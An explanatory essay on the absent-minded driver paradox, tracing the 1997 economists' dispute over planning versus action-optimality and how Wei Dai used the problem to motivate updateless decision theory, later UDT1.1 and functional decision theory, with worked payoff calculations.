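# The Absent-Minded Driver as Motivation for Updateless Decision Theory

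## The 1997 problem and the economists' dispute

The absent-minded driver is a decision problem about a person who may face the same choice twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in 1997 in the journal *Games and Economic Behavior*, which printed a set of replies alongside their paper. The puzzle is that the best plan before the trip seems to stop being the best once the driver is on the road, although nothing unforeseen happens on the way. In 2009 Wei Dai used the problem on the discussion site LessWrong to argue for what became known as updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a general policy and carries it out without first revising its probabilities based on what it observes. The two sides in the 1997 dispute disagreed about how a driver at an intersection ought to reason, though they agreed about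 what he should do and about most of the arithmetic.

### The drive home

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver sitting in a bar late at night, planning his trip home by highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the road, which is worth 1. He knows in the bar that when he reaches an intersection, he will not be able to tell whether it is the first or the second, because he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

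Game theorists call a group of decision points that an agent cannot tell apart an information set. An agent has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set come with the same record of his earlier situations and moves. A card player who forgets which card he was dealt lacks perfect recall. The driver lacks it in a more unusual way, because his two indistinguishable points lie on one path and he can reach the second only through the first. Piccione and Rubinstein named this absentmindedness. It need not involve amnesia. A driver at the 17th exit of a long highway may picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that this is the 17th.

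Suppose first that he has no coin or other random device, so he must plan to do the same thing at every intersection he reaches. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so he plans to continue. Then he arrives at an intersection. A driver who always continues passes through both, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, and exiting now looks worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice the value of his plan. But if he is a driver who exits because of this reasoning, he would have left the highway at the first intersection. He must therefore be at the first one now, where he ought to continue, and the argument starts again.

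With a random device he can do better. Let p be the probability that he continues at an intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives an expected payoff of 1.25.

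The driver gains by randomising, which is unusual for a lone decision maker with no opponent to outguess. If he tossed his coin once, in the bar, and followed the result throughout, he would get an average of 0 and 1, which can never beat 1. He has to toss afresh at each intersection, because only then can he continue at one and exit at the next. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof, which goes back to work by J. R. Isbell in 1957, that randomising can bring such a gain only when there is absentmindedness. If no path crosses an information set twice, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities the agent uses there, so he does at least as well by always choosing the action with the largest coefficient. The driver's payoff contains p² because the same probability applies at both intersections, and so it can be highest at a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Conversely, any problem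 with absentmindedness can be given payoffs that make randomising strictly better, for example by attaching the only prize to an outcome that requires different actions at the same information set.

### The change of mind at the intersection

The coin does not remove the conflict. Suppose the driver has settled on p = 2/3 and reaches an intersection. Over many such trips he would come to the first intersection every time and to the second on two trips in three, so the odds are 3 to 2, and his probability α of being at the first is 0.6. Now let him reconsider p, on the understanding that his new choice will govern this intersection and any later one. At the first intersection the whole trip lies ahead of him and p is worth 4p − 3p². At the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Weighting the two by his location belief gives

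α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = (7α − 3)/6α, or at zero where that is negative. With α = 0.6 the answer is p = 1/3. The driver expects 1.8 from switching to 1/3 and 1.6 from keeping to his plan, so he wants to switch. Yet a driver who followed p = 1/3 on every trip would average exactly 1, no more than if he had driven straight to the motel.

The figure of 1.8 is inconsistent because it combines the location belief of a driver who continues two times in three with the behaviour of one who continues one time in three. Once he has adopted 1/3, his α should rise to 3/4, and the same formula then recommends 1/2; from 1/2 it recommends 5/12, and so on in shrinking steps. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an encyclopedia-style article, derives the point where the revisions stop. A driver who believes he continues with probability q will revise to (4 − 3q)/6, which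 equals q only at 4/9. At p = 4/9 he has no wish to revise, but he earns only 32/27, about 1.19, compared with the 1.33 he could have had by sticking to the plan he made in the bar. For Piccione and Rubinstein this is the only time-consistent strategy, meaning that no other strategy for the rest of the trip looks better at an intersection, given beliefs that fit the strategy under review.

Economists usually explain a change of plan by a change in tastes or by new information. Neither applies to the driver, whose preferences are constant and who knew for certain that he would reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two principles that each seem nearly undeniable. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again when the time comes to act, unless his information or preferences have changed. The second is that a person should always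 maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs. In most decision problems, the two principles do not conflict.

The conflict does not depend on one particular way of forming the location belief. Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a rule that divides each trip's probability evenly among the intersections the trip passes through. Under this rule, α is 2/3 for a driver with p = 2/3, and he then wants to lower p to 5/12.

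### What the driver controls

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, game theorists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thought the example was good but the analysis was wrong. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), they argued that the driver weighs different things in the bar and on the road, but that there is no inconsistency between the two. They objected to letting him reset p for both intersections at once. At either intersection, he can decide only what to do there. He knows that whatever reasoning persuades him at one will also persuade him at the other, which limits the answers he can coherently reach but does not give him control over the other choice.

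The philosopher Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, reports the payoff function that follows from this view. Let the driver continue with probability q at the other intersection, and let p be his choice at this one. His chance of being at the first is 1/(1 + q). If he is there, p is worth 4p(1 − q) + pq; if he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p. Together these come to

(4p + 4q − 6pq)/(1 + q).

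For any given q this is a straight line in p with slope (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). If q is below 2/3, the line rises and he should continue for certain. If q is above 2/3, it falls and he should exit for certain. His best choice differs from q in both cases, but the two must match if he reasons the same way at both intersections. At q = 2/3 the line is flat at 8/5, so every choice of p is equally good, and 2/3 is the only value he has no reason to depart from. Aumann and his co-authors called a choice that passes this test action-optimal, and the plan made in the bar passes it.

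If the driver cannot randomize, no plan is action-optimal. Let p be the probability that he continues at the current intersection. If he assumes he always continues at the other intersection, his expected payoff is 2 − p, so he prefers to exit. If he assumes he always exits there, his expected payoff is 4p, so he prefers to continue. Wei Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) presents this as an objection to action-optimality, since always continuing is still plainly better than always exiting.

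The match between bar and intersection would hold for other payoffs too. If the driver could set separate probabilities p₁ and p₂ for the two intersections, his expected payoff would be 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂. When both equal q, raising p₁ alone changes this payoff at the rate 4 − 3q, and raising p₂ alone changes it at the rate −3q. The sum, 4 − 6q, is the slope the planner uses in the bar. The slope at the intersection is this sum divided by 1 + q, the average number of intersections he reaches. The division turns a total over the trip into an average over visits, and the slope is still zero at the same q.

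*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) generalizes this by proving that the choices that survive the one-intersection test are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the planning problem, the points that satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a maximum. Computer scientists now treat the test as an application of causal decision theory, which rates an act by its effects and takes everything else as fixed. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls it the "CDT equilibrium", in which the player asks whether to deviate "just this one time", and credits Piccione and Rubinstein, among others.

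A policy can satisfy first-order conditions without being the best one, and the same is true of action-optimality. If the payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, always continuing earns 2 and is action-optimal. Always exiting earns only 1 but is also action-optimal, because a driver who expects to exit at the next intersection does worse by passing this one. Aumann, Hart and Perry accepted that the test could leave a driver with an inferior policy, but replied that the driver can coordinate his choices at the two intersections only at the planning stage.

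Schwarz raised a different objection. A driver who is sure that q = 2/3 is indifferent among all values of p, so he has no reason to pick 2/3. He can foresee the same indifference at the other intersection, so it is hard to see what justifies his certainty that q = 2/3. The objection seems right about the calculation, which shows that 2/3 is stable once the driver expects it but not how he comes to expect it. Remembering the plan would be enough to explain his expectation. Schwarz also claimed that the test has no solution if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1, but this is mistaken. The slope at the intersection is then proportional to 3 − 6q, and both the test and the plan give 1/2.

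A smaller puzzle remains that does not involve changing the plan. A driver who keeps to p = 2/3 values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 at an intersection. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out in the symposium that he would think 4/3 a fair offer to abandon the trip before it began, but would refuse it afterward. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, isolated the effect by considering a passenger with no control over the car, which exits with probability ½ at each of two indistinguishable intersections. A $30 ticket pays $100 if the car passes both. At the start the chance of that is 1/4, and the ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection the passenger puts the chance at 1/3, and the ticket gains $3⅓. Both valuations are correct even though he has learned nothing, because a passenger who buys at intersections buys at every one the car reaches. Half the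 time he ends with one losing ticket, a quarter of the time with two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time with two winners. His average profit is $5 because the tickets he buys at the second intersection gain more than those he buys at the first lose.

### The authors' reply

Piccione and Rubinstein could hardly object to the arithmetic behind action-optimality, because it was already in their paper. They called it the "modified multiself" approach, thanked Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions that shaped it, and proved that every optimal strategy satisfies it. In this approach, the driver treats himself at the other intersection as a twin whose behaviour is fixed. With α = 3/5 and a twin who continues with probability 2/3, exiting and continuing are each worth 8/5. But Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept that a rational driver has to see his other self this way.

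*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) sorts the responses by two questions: whether there is a planning stage before the trip, and whether a person can control at one moment what he does later. Aumann, Hart and Perry allow a planning stage and give the driver control of his present action only. Pierpaolo Battigalli also allows planning, and lets an agent who reconsiders change his present act along with his behaviour in situations the original plan would never have brought about. Halpern assumes that the driver replans only the first time he reaches an intersection, which sets α to 1 and makes his problem identical to the planner's. Itzhak Gilboa drops the planning stage and replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may be called on to act first. These approaches all give p = 2/3. Barton Lipman described another, in which the driver assumes that he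 will also follow later the strategy he picks now, and this leads back to 4/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein questioned each argument. They asked why Halpern's driver, who infers from his wish to change the plan that he must be at the first intersection, infers nothing from having no such wish. Gilboa's game has a second equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which the real driver cannot achieve with any strategy, so the game is not quite the same as the driver's problem. Against Battigalli, they argued that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order, like an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell it to fire.

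Piccione and Rubinstein were blunter in answering Aumann and his colleagues, who had dismissed control over the other intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". They asked what process leads a driver to believe that a change in his present action is an isolated event that gives no evidence of what he will do when identical circumstances recur. They also refused to set aside the case without a coin as uninteresting, arguing that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, which may not include a random device.

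They then offered a new version of the paradox. Suppose a program takes the three payoffs as input and computes the rational probability of continuing, and the driver runs it at each intersection. After each run he can type Y to act on the output, or N to erase the program and install another that continues with some stated probability p* from then on. Intuitively, a driver with a rational program should type Y whatever p* is. But if the program's output is 2/3 and he believes he has always typed Y before, N has the higher expected payoff for some values of p*. On the figures above, this holds for every value between 0 and 2/3. The only output for which N never has the higher expected payoff is 4/9. (The reply prints 5/9 as the chance of continuing here, but that is the chance of exiting, as printed correctly a few pages earlier.) They added that one can easily devise a test that the 4/9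 program fails. Offering the driver the replacement in the bar would be one such test.

The test is ingenious because typing N also affects the next intersection, so the driver needs no mysterious power over his other self. But this also makes it a different problem from the original. Suppose p* is 1/3 and the driver knows that he will be offered the choice on every run. He earns 4/3 if he always types Y, but 11/8 if he types Y at random with probability 3/4, because a replacement made at the second intersection raises his chance of exiting there. A planner in the bar who foresaw the offer would also plan to type N sometimes. The temptation to type N is therefore weaker evidence of a split between planning and acting than it seems, and the intuition that a rational driver always types Y should be abandoned.

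Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they were "still confused" about the resolution. They agreed with Lipman that there is no one true model of an agent with imperfect recall, and concluded that decision theory and game theory cannot give sharp answers in such cases. But in their original paper they had called commitment to the plan made in the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They also mentioned there, without developing it, a resolution that none of the responses they classified had adopted. In the statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory, a state of the world is something the agent's act does not affect. "Being at the second intersection" is not such a state, because whether the driver gets there depends on the policy he is evaluating. One might therefore give up maximising expected payoff from a location belief wherever that belief depends on the agent's own choices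 at the same information set.

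## Wei Dai's 2009 argument for choosing a policy

Wei Dai's answer to the driver problem does not use the driver's belief about his location. Dai set out the underlying theory on LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, before posting about the driver on 16 September. The August post does not use the word "updateless", but *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice, identifies its proposal as what people later called UDT1. The chronology also lists a March 2006 email that Dai later described as "a 2006 proto-UDT".

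The theory therefore predates the driver post. In 2012 Dai collected the problems behind it in *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, leaving out any that came up after the August post. The list includes Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma, uncertainty about one's own place in the world, and the question of how to make decisions if every possible world exists. Dai told a commenter that the first link on the list leads to a post he wrote in 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. Like the driver, a person with copies may not be able to tell which of several positions he occupies. In September 2009 Dai used the driver problem to showcase the theory because distinguished economists had published on the problem and he thought his theory handled it better.

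### How UDT1 chooses

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, a string that encodes all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Running S to find Y doesn't help, because the question is which algorithm S should be.

UDT1 compares possible outputs by what follows from them, starting with what follows inside other programs. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X gets Y back, and its later steps may depend on that. The same choice settles what happens in a program that calls some other routine, provided that routine always gives the same outputs as S. Dai then treats the physical world as one more program with S embedded in it. An agent that is unsure which program describes its world works with a list of candidates, and has a utility function over the ways in which they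 might run. Let E be one complete record of how all the candidates run, U(E) its utility, and P_Y(E) the probability of that record if S returns Y on X. UDT1 returns the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) U(E).

The probabilities P_Y come from a placeholder that Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". What a program would do if S returned Y is a mathematical fact that S may be unable to work out. Dai's list of open problems included how to handle uncertainty about such facts and how to turn preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

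An ordinary Bayesian agent would use X to rule out some of the candidate worlds, rescale the probabilities of the rest, and then choose. UDT1 keeps the original probabilities. Often this makes no difference, because a world program that never calls S with X, and does not depend on S's output on X in any other way, runs the same whatever that output is. The two methods can choose differently when a world that X rules out still depends on what S would output on X.

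Dai's example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had posed on LessWrong in March 2009. Someone who can predict the agent's behaviour tosses a coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he pays the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. An agent that discards the tails world after seeing heads keeps its money. An agent using UDT1 pays, because it still gives each world a probability of one half. With a perfect predictor, paying leaves the agent with $0 in one world and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 in both.

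In a second example from the same post, the theory reproduces Bayesian reasoning. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S must give a probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. Its input is the record of draws so far. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders of draws is to answer with the proportion of red balls among those remaining, so S gives 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian would give the same probabilities, but S reaches them without revising any probability, because it can give a different answer for each record.

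### The driver as a program

In the post on the driver, Dai at first said only that UDT is "essentially equivalent to planning-optimality" in such problems. When a commenter asked for the steps, Dai added a short program that represents the trip. It takes two random strings, i and j. At the first intersection it calls S on i, and if S returns EXIT, the payoff is 0. Otherwise it calls S on j, and the payoff is 4 for EXIT and 1 for CONTINUE.

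The strings contain no information about where the driver is. They serve as a coin, because S can give different answers for different strings. If S returns CONTINUE on a share p of all strings, the payoff averaged over every i and j is 4p − 3p², the same as when the driver plans in the bar, and the best share is 2/3. Dai explained that it does not matter which strings make up that share, because S is comparing whole mappings from inputs to outputs. To model a driver without a coin, one deletes i and j. Both calls then return the same answer, and CONTINUE is better, with a payoff of 1 compared with 0 for EXIT.

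This calculation does not use the location belief α. The program may call S once or twice, depending on what S returns, but it assigns a payoff only once, at the end. S therefore does not need to weight the possibility of being at the first intersection against that of being at the second, and its choice does not depend on whether α should be 3/5 or 2/3. S also does not need to search for a policy that remains optimal when reconsidered at an intersection.

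### Where action-optimality gives no guidance

Dai contrasted choosing a policy with action-optimality, the economists' test of the choice at a single intersection. He objected that the test is more complicated than the planning calculation, that no choice passes it if the driver cannot randomize, and that it does not identify the best policy when several pass.

The third drawback can be severe. Take the payoffs mentioned earlier: 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. A policy p earns

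(1 − p) + 2p²

on average. Now suppose the driver is at an intersection and continues with probability q at the other one. If he is at the first, continuing is worth 2q and exiting is worth 1. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 2 and exiting is worth 0. Weighting these by 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q), the gain from continuing here is

(4q − 1)/(1 + q).

The driver wants to exit when q is below 1/4 and to continue when it is above 1/4, and he is indifferent at exactly 1/4. The policies 0, 1/4 and 1 therefore pass the test, with average payoffs of 1, 0.875 and 2 respectively. The policy 1/4 passes even though it has the lowest average payoff of any policy. The planning calculation gives p = 1.

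With these payoffs, the test works if the driver chooses, among the policies that pass it, the one that looks most valuable from an intersection. This fix fails in an example from the economists, which has three indistinguishable intersections. The exits are worth 7, 0 and 22 in order, and driving past all three is worth 2.

| Payoffs | Policies that pass (p) | Average per trip | Value as reckoned at an intersection |
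|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1/4 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7, 0, 22, 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7, 0, 22, 2 | 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 7, 0, 22, 2 | 1/2 | 6.5 | 7.14 |

In the longer problem, always exiting earns the most, but p = 1/2 looks better to a driver already on the road. This is because the roadside average counts a trip three times if it reaches the third intersection, where the expected payoff is highest. The driver needs the planning calculation to choose among the policies that pass the test, and once he has done that calculation, the test adds nothing to his decision.

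### Whether the economists overlooked the plan

Dai asked why the economists had not settled for a driver who remembers the plan, or recomputes it at each intersection, and carries it out. He wrote that they "never bothered to argue against it" and guessed at the reasons. The answer may have seemed too obvious to publish. It also ignores the probability of being at the first intersection, which intuitively ought to matter. The economists may have been thinking of humans, to whom the answer seems alien, rather than an AI that can rewrite its own decision procedure. Aumann's background in game theory may have made a test resembling an equilibrium seem natural. And they were trying to resolve one paradox without a collection of related ones to consider alongside it. A commenter added that decision theorists had already accepted that rational agents do badly in certain problems, so accepting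 another was easy. Another advised Dai to ask the economists instead of guessing. Dai replied that he was more interested in the plausible explanations than in the actual one, because a plausible reason for an error can be instructive even if nobody made the error for that reason.

Dai was right that Aumann and colleagues gave no argument against recomputing the plan on the road, but wrong to suggest that they had passed over remembering it. They held that the best plan always passes the test on the road. In the example with three intersections, they said that the driver should pick the best policy before he sets out, and that if he has done so "there is no problem". If he picked one of the other two by mistake, he should keep to it, so they did want him to remember his plan. Of a driver who has no plan to remember and works one out on the road, they wrote only that he "will have some hard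 thinking to do". This is strange, since he could repeat the easy calculation from the bar.

Like Wei Dai, Piccione and Rubinstein read the paper as a "strong endorsement" of the view that action-optimality is the only correct approach.

In a 2010 LessWrong thread, a reader called Perplexed defended the economists and called Dai's post condescending. Perplexed said they "never abandoned planning optimality" and offered action-optimality only as the right method for someone who insists on reasoning from the intersection. Dai asked where they had said so. Perplexed first cited a footnote that describes an action-optimal choice as an equilibrium between the driver at one intersection and the driver at the other, then conceded that it didn't support the point and cited the example with three intersections instead. Dai came to think that, in the economists' account, the driver computes the plan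 in advance, remembers it, works out at each intersection which choices are action-optimal, and takes the one that matches the plan. Perplexed agreed with this reading, and Dai's remaining complaint was that this is a roundabout way of following the plan.

Perplexed suspected that the extra step would help in richer problems, such as one where a driver passes a billboard showing the lunch menu at his favourite restaurant, turns left or right depending on the menu, and then meets intersections that all look alike. Once the driver has acted on the billboard, Perplexed suggested, perhaps he should stop relying on the original plan. Perplexed gave no numbers, and there is a general reason to doubt that any would show a benefit. Whatever procedure the driver follows, it leads him to continue with some probability after each thing he might observe, including each menu. The procedure therefore amounts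 to a policy, and it cannot do better than the best policy.

### The missing location belief

Two of the most popular comments on Dai's post dealt with the original paradox. A user called taw objected that the driver cannot assume a value for α and then choose p, because α depends on p. Another, pengvado, gave the dependence as α = 1/(1 + p) and found that substituting it still gives the wrong answer, a p of about 0.53. Pengvado explained that the calculation double counts, because a trip through both intersections contributes two visits but has only one payoff. The resulting expected payoff is correct for pricing bets offered separately at every intersection, but is not the quantity to maximise when choosing p.

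Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had started LessWrong earlier that year, urged readers to vote the comments up and wrote that he had not expected to see the problem "solved in the comments like that". Dai answered that the problem was less to spot the errors in Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning than to find a general decision algorithm that makes the right choices and, if possible, also makes "epistemic sense". In 2016 Yudkowsky added a note to his comment saying that Dai was correct. He had been new to the absent-minded driver problem and had misunderstood what Dai was after.

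Dai admitted in the same exchange that UDT met only the first of these two demands. It works, but it doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection, so "epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying". A driver on the road can wonder where he is and can accept or refuse bets about it, yet UDT yields his p of 2/3 without any account of what he should believe. He could hold any belief about his location, or none, and drive the same way. Dai asked whether Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, then unpublished, would do better, but said it was not specified formally enough for him to apply.

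### Hints about the intersection

UDT does not depend on the driver's belief about his location, but it can still use evidence. This came up when a commenter, SilasBarta, gave the driver a weak clue to where he was. SilasBarta calculated that if the clue had less than about a 52% chance of being right, the driver would do better to ignore it and continue with probability 2/3. Dai traced this odd result to an assumption that the driver must obey the clue, always continuing when it indicates the first intersection and always exiting when it indicates the second.

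Dai's own version settles the hints with a die roll before the trip. With probability 0.49 the driver sees "first" at both intersections, and with probability 0.49 he sees "second" at both. With the remaining probability of 0.02 each hint is correct. A policy now consists of two numbers: p, the probability of continuing after "first", and q, the probability of continuing after "second". Its expected payoff is

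0.49(4p − 3p²) + 0.49(4q − 3q²) + 0.02(4p − 3pq).

The expected payoff is highest at p = 0.6806 and q = 0.6528, where it is 1.33389. Without hints, the driver can get at most 1.33333. The improvement is tiny because the hints carry almost no information, but the best policy still adjusts slightly for them. A driver who did keep a belief about location under the thirder rule, which counts visits over many trips, would also change it only slightly, from 0.600 to about 0.605 after "first" and 0.595 after "second".

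The driver should respond more strongly to more reliable hints. Dai also tried weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A driver who always obeys these hints exits at the first intersection in 40% of cases, passes both exits in another 40% and gets home in the remaining 20%. He averages 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2, which is less than he would earn by ignoring the hints. The best policy continues with probability 8/9 after "first" and 4/9 after "second", and earns 1.42.

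SilasBarta objected that obedience should earn 1.68, and the two argued until it became clear that they had different hints in mind. In Dai's problem, a misleading roll always gives the driver the same hint at both intersections. SilasBarta assumed hints that were right or wrong independently at each intersection, and 1.68 is correct for those hints at 60% accuracy. Independent hints are more useful because they can differ between the two intersections, so the driver can also use them to randomize. Even at 51% accuracy, they raise the best payoff to about 1.36, for a driver who always continues after "first" and continues about 31% of the time after "second".

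## From the 2009 discussion to UDT1.1 and functional decision theory

Wei Dai's program for the driver does not quite fit UDT1, the theory he had published a month earlier. A UDT1 agent chooses the best output for the one input it received, but in the driver thread Dai had the agent compare whole mappings from inputs to outputs. Vladimir Nesov wrote the rule for whole mappings as s* = argmax EU(s), where s ranges over every strategy available to the driver.

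The two rules can give different results once the driver has a random string. Suppose the string can only be a, b or c, with equal chances and a fresh draw at each intersection. He earns the most, 4/3, by exiting on exactly one of the three. Exiting on none or on two earns 1, and exiting on all three earns 0. Suppose he chooses only for the string in front of him, say b. If he assumes that the same reasoning gives the same answer on every string, continuing is worth 1 and exiting 0, so he always continues to the motel. If he assumes instead that he continues on a and c whatever he does on b, he should exit on b. But the same argument applies on a and c, so a driver who always follows it takes the first exit and earns 0. A driver who compares whole mappings from strings to actions finds three that tie for best, picks the first in some fixed order and follows it.

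### Two copies that must differ

Dai found the gap himself, though in a different problem. In a post of 19 February 2010, he wrote that when he applied UDT1 to sample problems, he had often described it as optimising the whole mapping. His original description had not included that step, and he had assumed it would somehow follow from choosing the best output for each input.

In his counterexample, Omega, a powerful being featured in many LessWrong thought experiments, copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without communicating. If the choices differ, each copy gets $10, and otherwise both get nothing. You are number 1, and UDT1 requires you to work out what follows if your algorithm returns A on input 1. If it follows that the algorithm also returns A on input 2, then by symmetry returning B on 1 means returning B on 2, and both options appear to earn nothing.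 If instead the other copy always does the opposite, both options appear to earn $10, so you may as well pick A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also picks A.

Under the revised theory, UDT1.1, the agent evaluates every complete mapping, finds the best one, f*, and only then looks up its own input X and returns f*(X). Here there are four mappings, and two of them win the money: A on input 1 and B on input 2, or the reverse. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in favor of the same mapping and return different letters.

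Several readers replied that the problem was easy, because anyone would pair 1 with A and 2 with B. Dai agreed, but his point was that an agent could not solve it just by considering how its own choice correlates with its copy's. Another objection was that no new theory was needed, because one could build a UDT1 agent whose "mathematical intuition" already contained the right pairing. UDT1 allows this because it leaves the intuition unspecified, but then the builder rather than the agent has solved the coordination problem. Dai also pointed out that the fix in UDT1.1 is straightforward only when all the agents share the same source code and preferences. Agents with different code may not list the mappings in the same order.

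LessWrong's encyclopedia-style page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a second example, in which the agent's choices have to match. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that expects to take $10 after tails does best to take $10 after heads. UDT1 can therefore yield $10, depending on the agent's prior beliefs, while UDT1.1 always yields $20.

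Dai's February post does not mention the driver, and its example involves copying rather than forgetting. He may have had the driver in mind when he referred to his earlier solutions, since the driver thread contains exactly the kind of description he was correcting. The driver problem has the same structure as the problem that led to UDT1.1, but there is no record that it prompted the change.

### Timeless decision theory

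Dai had developed UDT partly because he thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish his own proposal, timeless decision theory (TDT), soon. TDT takes the causal diagrams that causal decision theorists use and adds a node for the result of the agent's own computation. Anything that runs the same computation depends on this node, so when the agent imagines answering differently, it also imagines its copies, and anyone who predicts it accurately, responding accordingly.

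Dai's question about TDT and the driver had no definite answer while TDT lacked a formal statement. A shared node would link the choices at the two intersections, but that alone does not give 2/3. If the driver also weights his payoff by a belief about his location that counts each visit to an intersection separately, he double counts, as pengvado described, and continues with probability 0.53. To get 2/3, he must also count each trip only once, as he did when planning in the bar. Arbital accordingly attributes the answer 2/3 to "the updateless form" of TDT.

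In Nesov's general account, a TDT agent chooses an action in each state of knowledge, whereas an updateless agent chooses a whole strategy, a function from states of knowledge to actions. He thought a TDT agent would want to rewrite itself to be more like an updateless agent, much as a CDT agent would want to rewrite itself to follow TDT. But he also called the updateless idea "rather vacuous", because it avoids later regrets almost by definition and gives little guidance on how to find the strategy. Yudkowsky replied that Dai's version did more, because its agent could make the correct decision on the spot without fixing a strategy once and for all from some privileged vantage point. In the February post, Dai suspected that TDT had the same bug as UDT1 but said he did not understand TDT well enough to be sure.

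### Functional decision theory at the exits

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, gave the shared node a formal statement. In their functional decision theory (FDT), the agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. It has a probability distribution P, a graph G showing what depends on what, and an observation x. Somewhere in the graph is a variable, here called F, for the output of the agent's decision function when run on P, G and x. The rule is

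FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(F = a)],

where V is the value of the outcome. The operator "do", which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything downstream of it, leaving the rest alone.

The corresponding rule for CDT sets the variable for the agent's physical act, which leaves copies of the agent and predictions about it unchanged. It also conditions on x, discarding the possibilities that x rules out, whereas FDT uses x only to determine which variable to set. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, a predictor with 99% accuracy puts $1,000,000 in a box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, will leave behind $1,000 in a second box. An FDT agent that can see the million still compares about $990,000 for leaving the $1,000 with at most $11,000 for taking it, because if its decision procedure chose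 to take the $1,000, the predictor would probably have left the first box empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theories on this problem, the original Newcomb problem and a case about smoking. The calculation below, which is not theirs, applies their formula to the driver. He observes the same thing at both intersections, so x is the same and there is only one F, on which both his acts depend. If he can only exit or continue, setting F to "exit" gives 0 and "continue" gives 1, so he continues. If he can randomise, let the output be a probability p of continuing, with a separate toss at each intersection. Setting F to p sets both acts to p, so the expected value is the planner's 4p − 3p², which is highest at 2/3. (The paper assumes a finite set of actions, so strictly his randomising device needs a limited number of settings, one of them 2/3.) A CDT driver who sets only his present act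 leaves the other at q, so his expected value is linear in p, as Aumann and his colleagues found.

This is the same as Dai's calculation, but the paper connects FDT to his work only loosely. Yudkowsky and Soares list a 2009 work of his among several containing ideas "reminiscent of FDT", alongside work by Wolfgang Spohn, Gary Drescher and David Gauthier, and mention influence only in connection with James Joyce's 1999 book on causal decision theory. Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, wrote that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style graphs and hopes for a method closer to EDT that would condition on the algorithm's output. The two methods agree for the driver, since conditioning on an output of p before the trip gives the same expression.

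The driver problem remained in use mainly as a teaching example. LessWrong's short wiki entry, *Absent-Minded Driver*, lists it as a problem for testing decision theories. Arbital, where Yudkowsky's circle explained its ideas to newcomers, classifies it as a Newcomb-like problem, but an unusual one because nobody is predicting the driver and only his poor memory links his two choices. It recommends the ordinary planning calculation, and describes it as strange that a reasonable answer should differ from the best policy or need a separate line of reasoning.

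### One answer or a whole policy

The FDT formula selects an action for the observation received, as UDT1 did in August 2009. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they prefer a version that selects policies, as UDT1.1 does. They add that the difference matters in some problems with several agents, but not in their paper. It does not matter for the ordinary driver either, because he has only one possible observation, so choosing an action for it is the same as choosing a policy.

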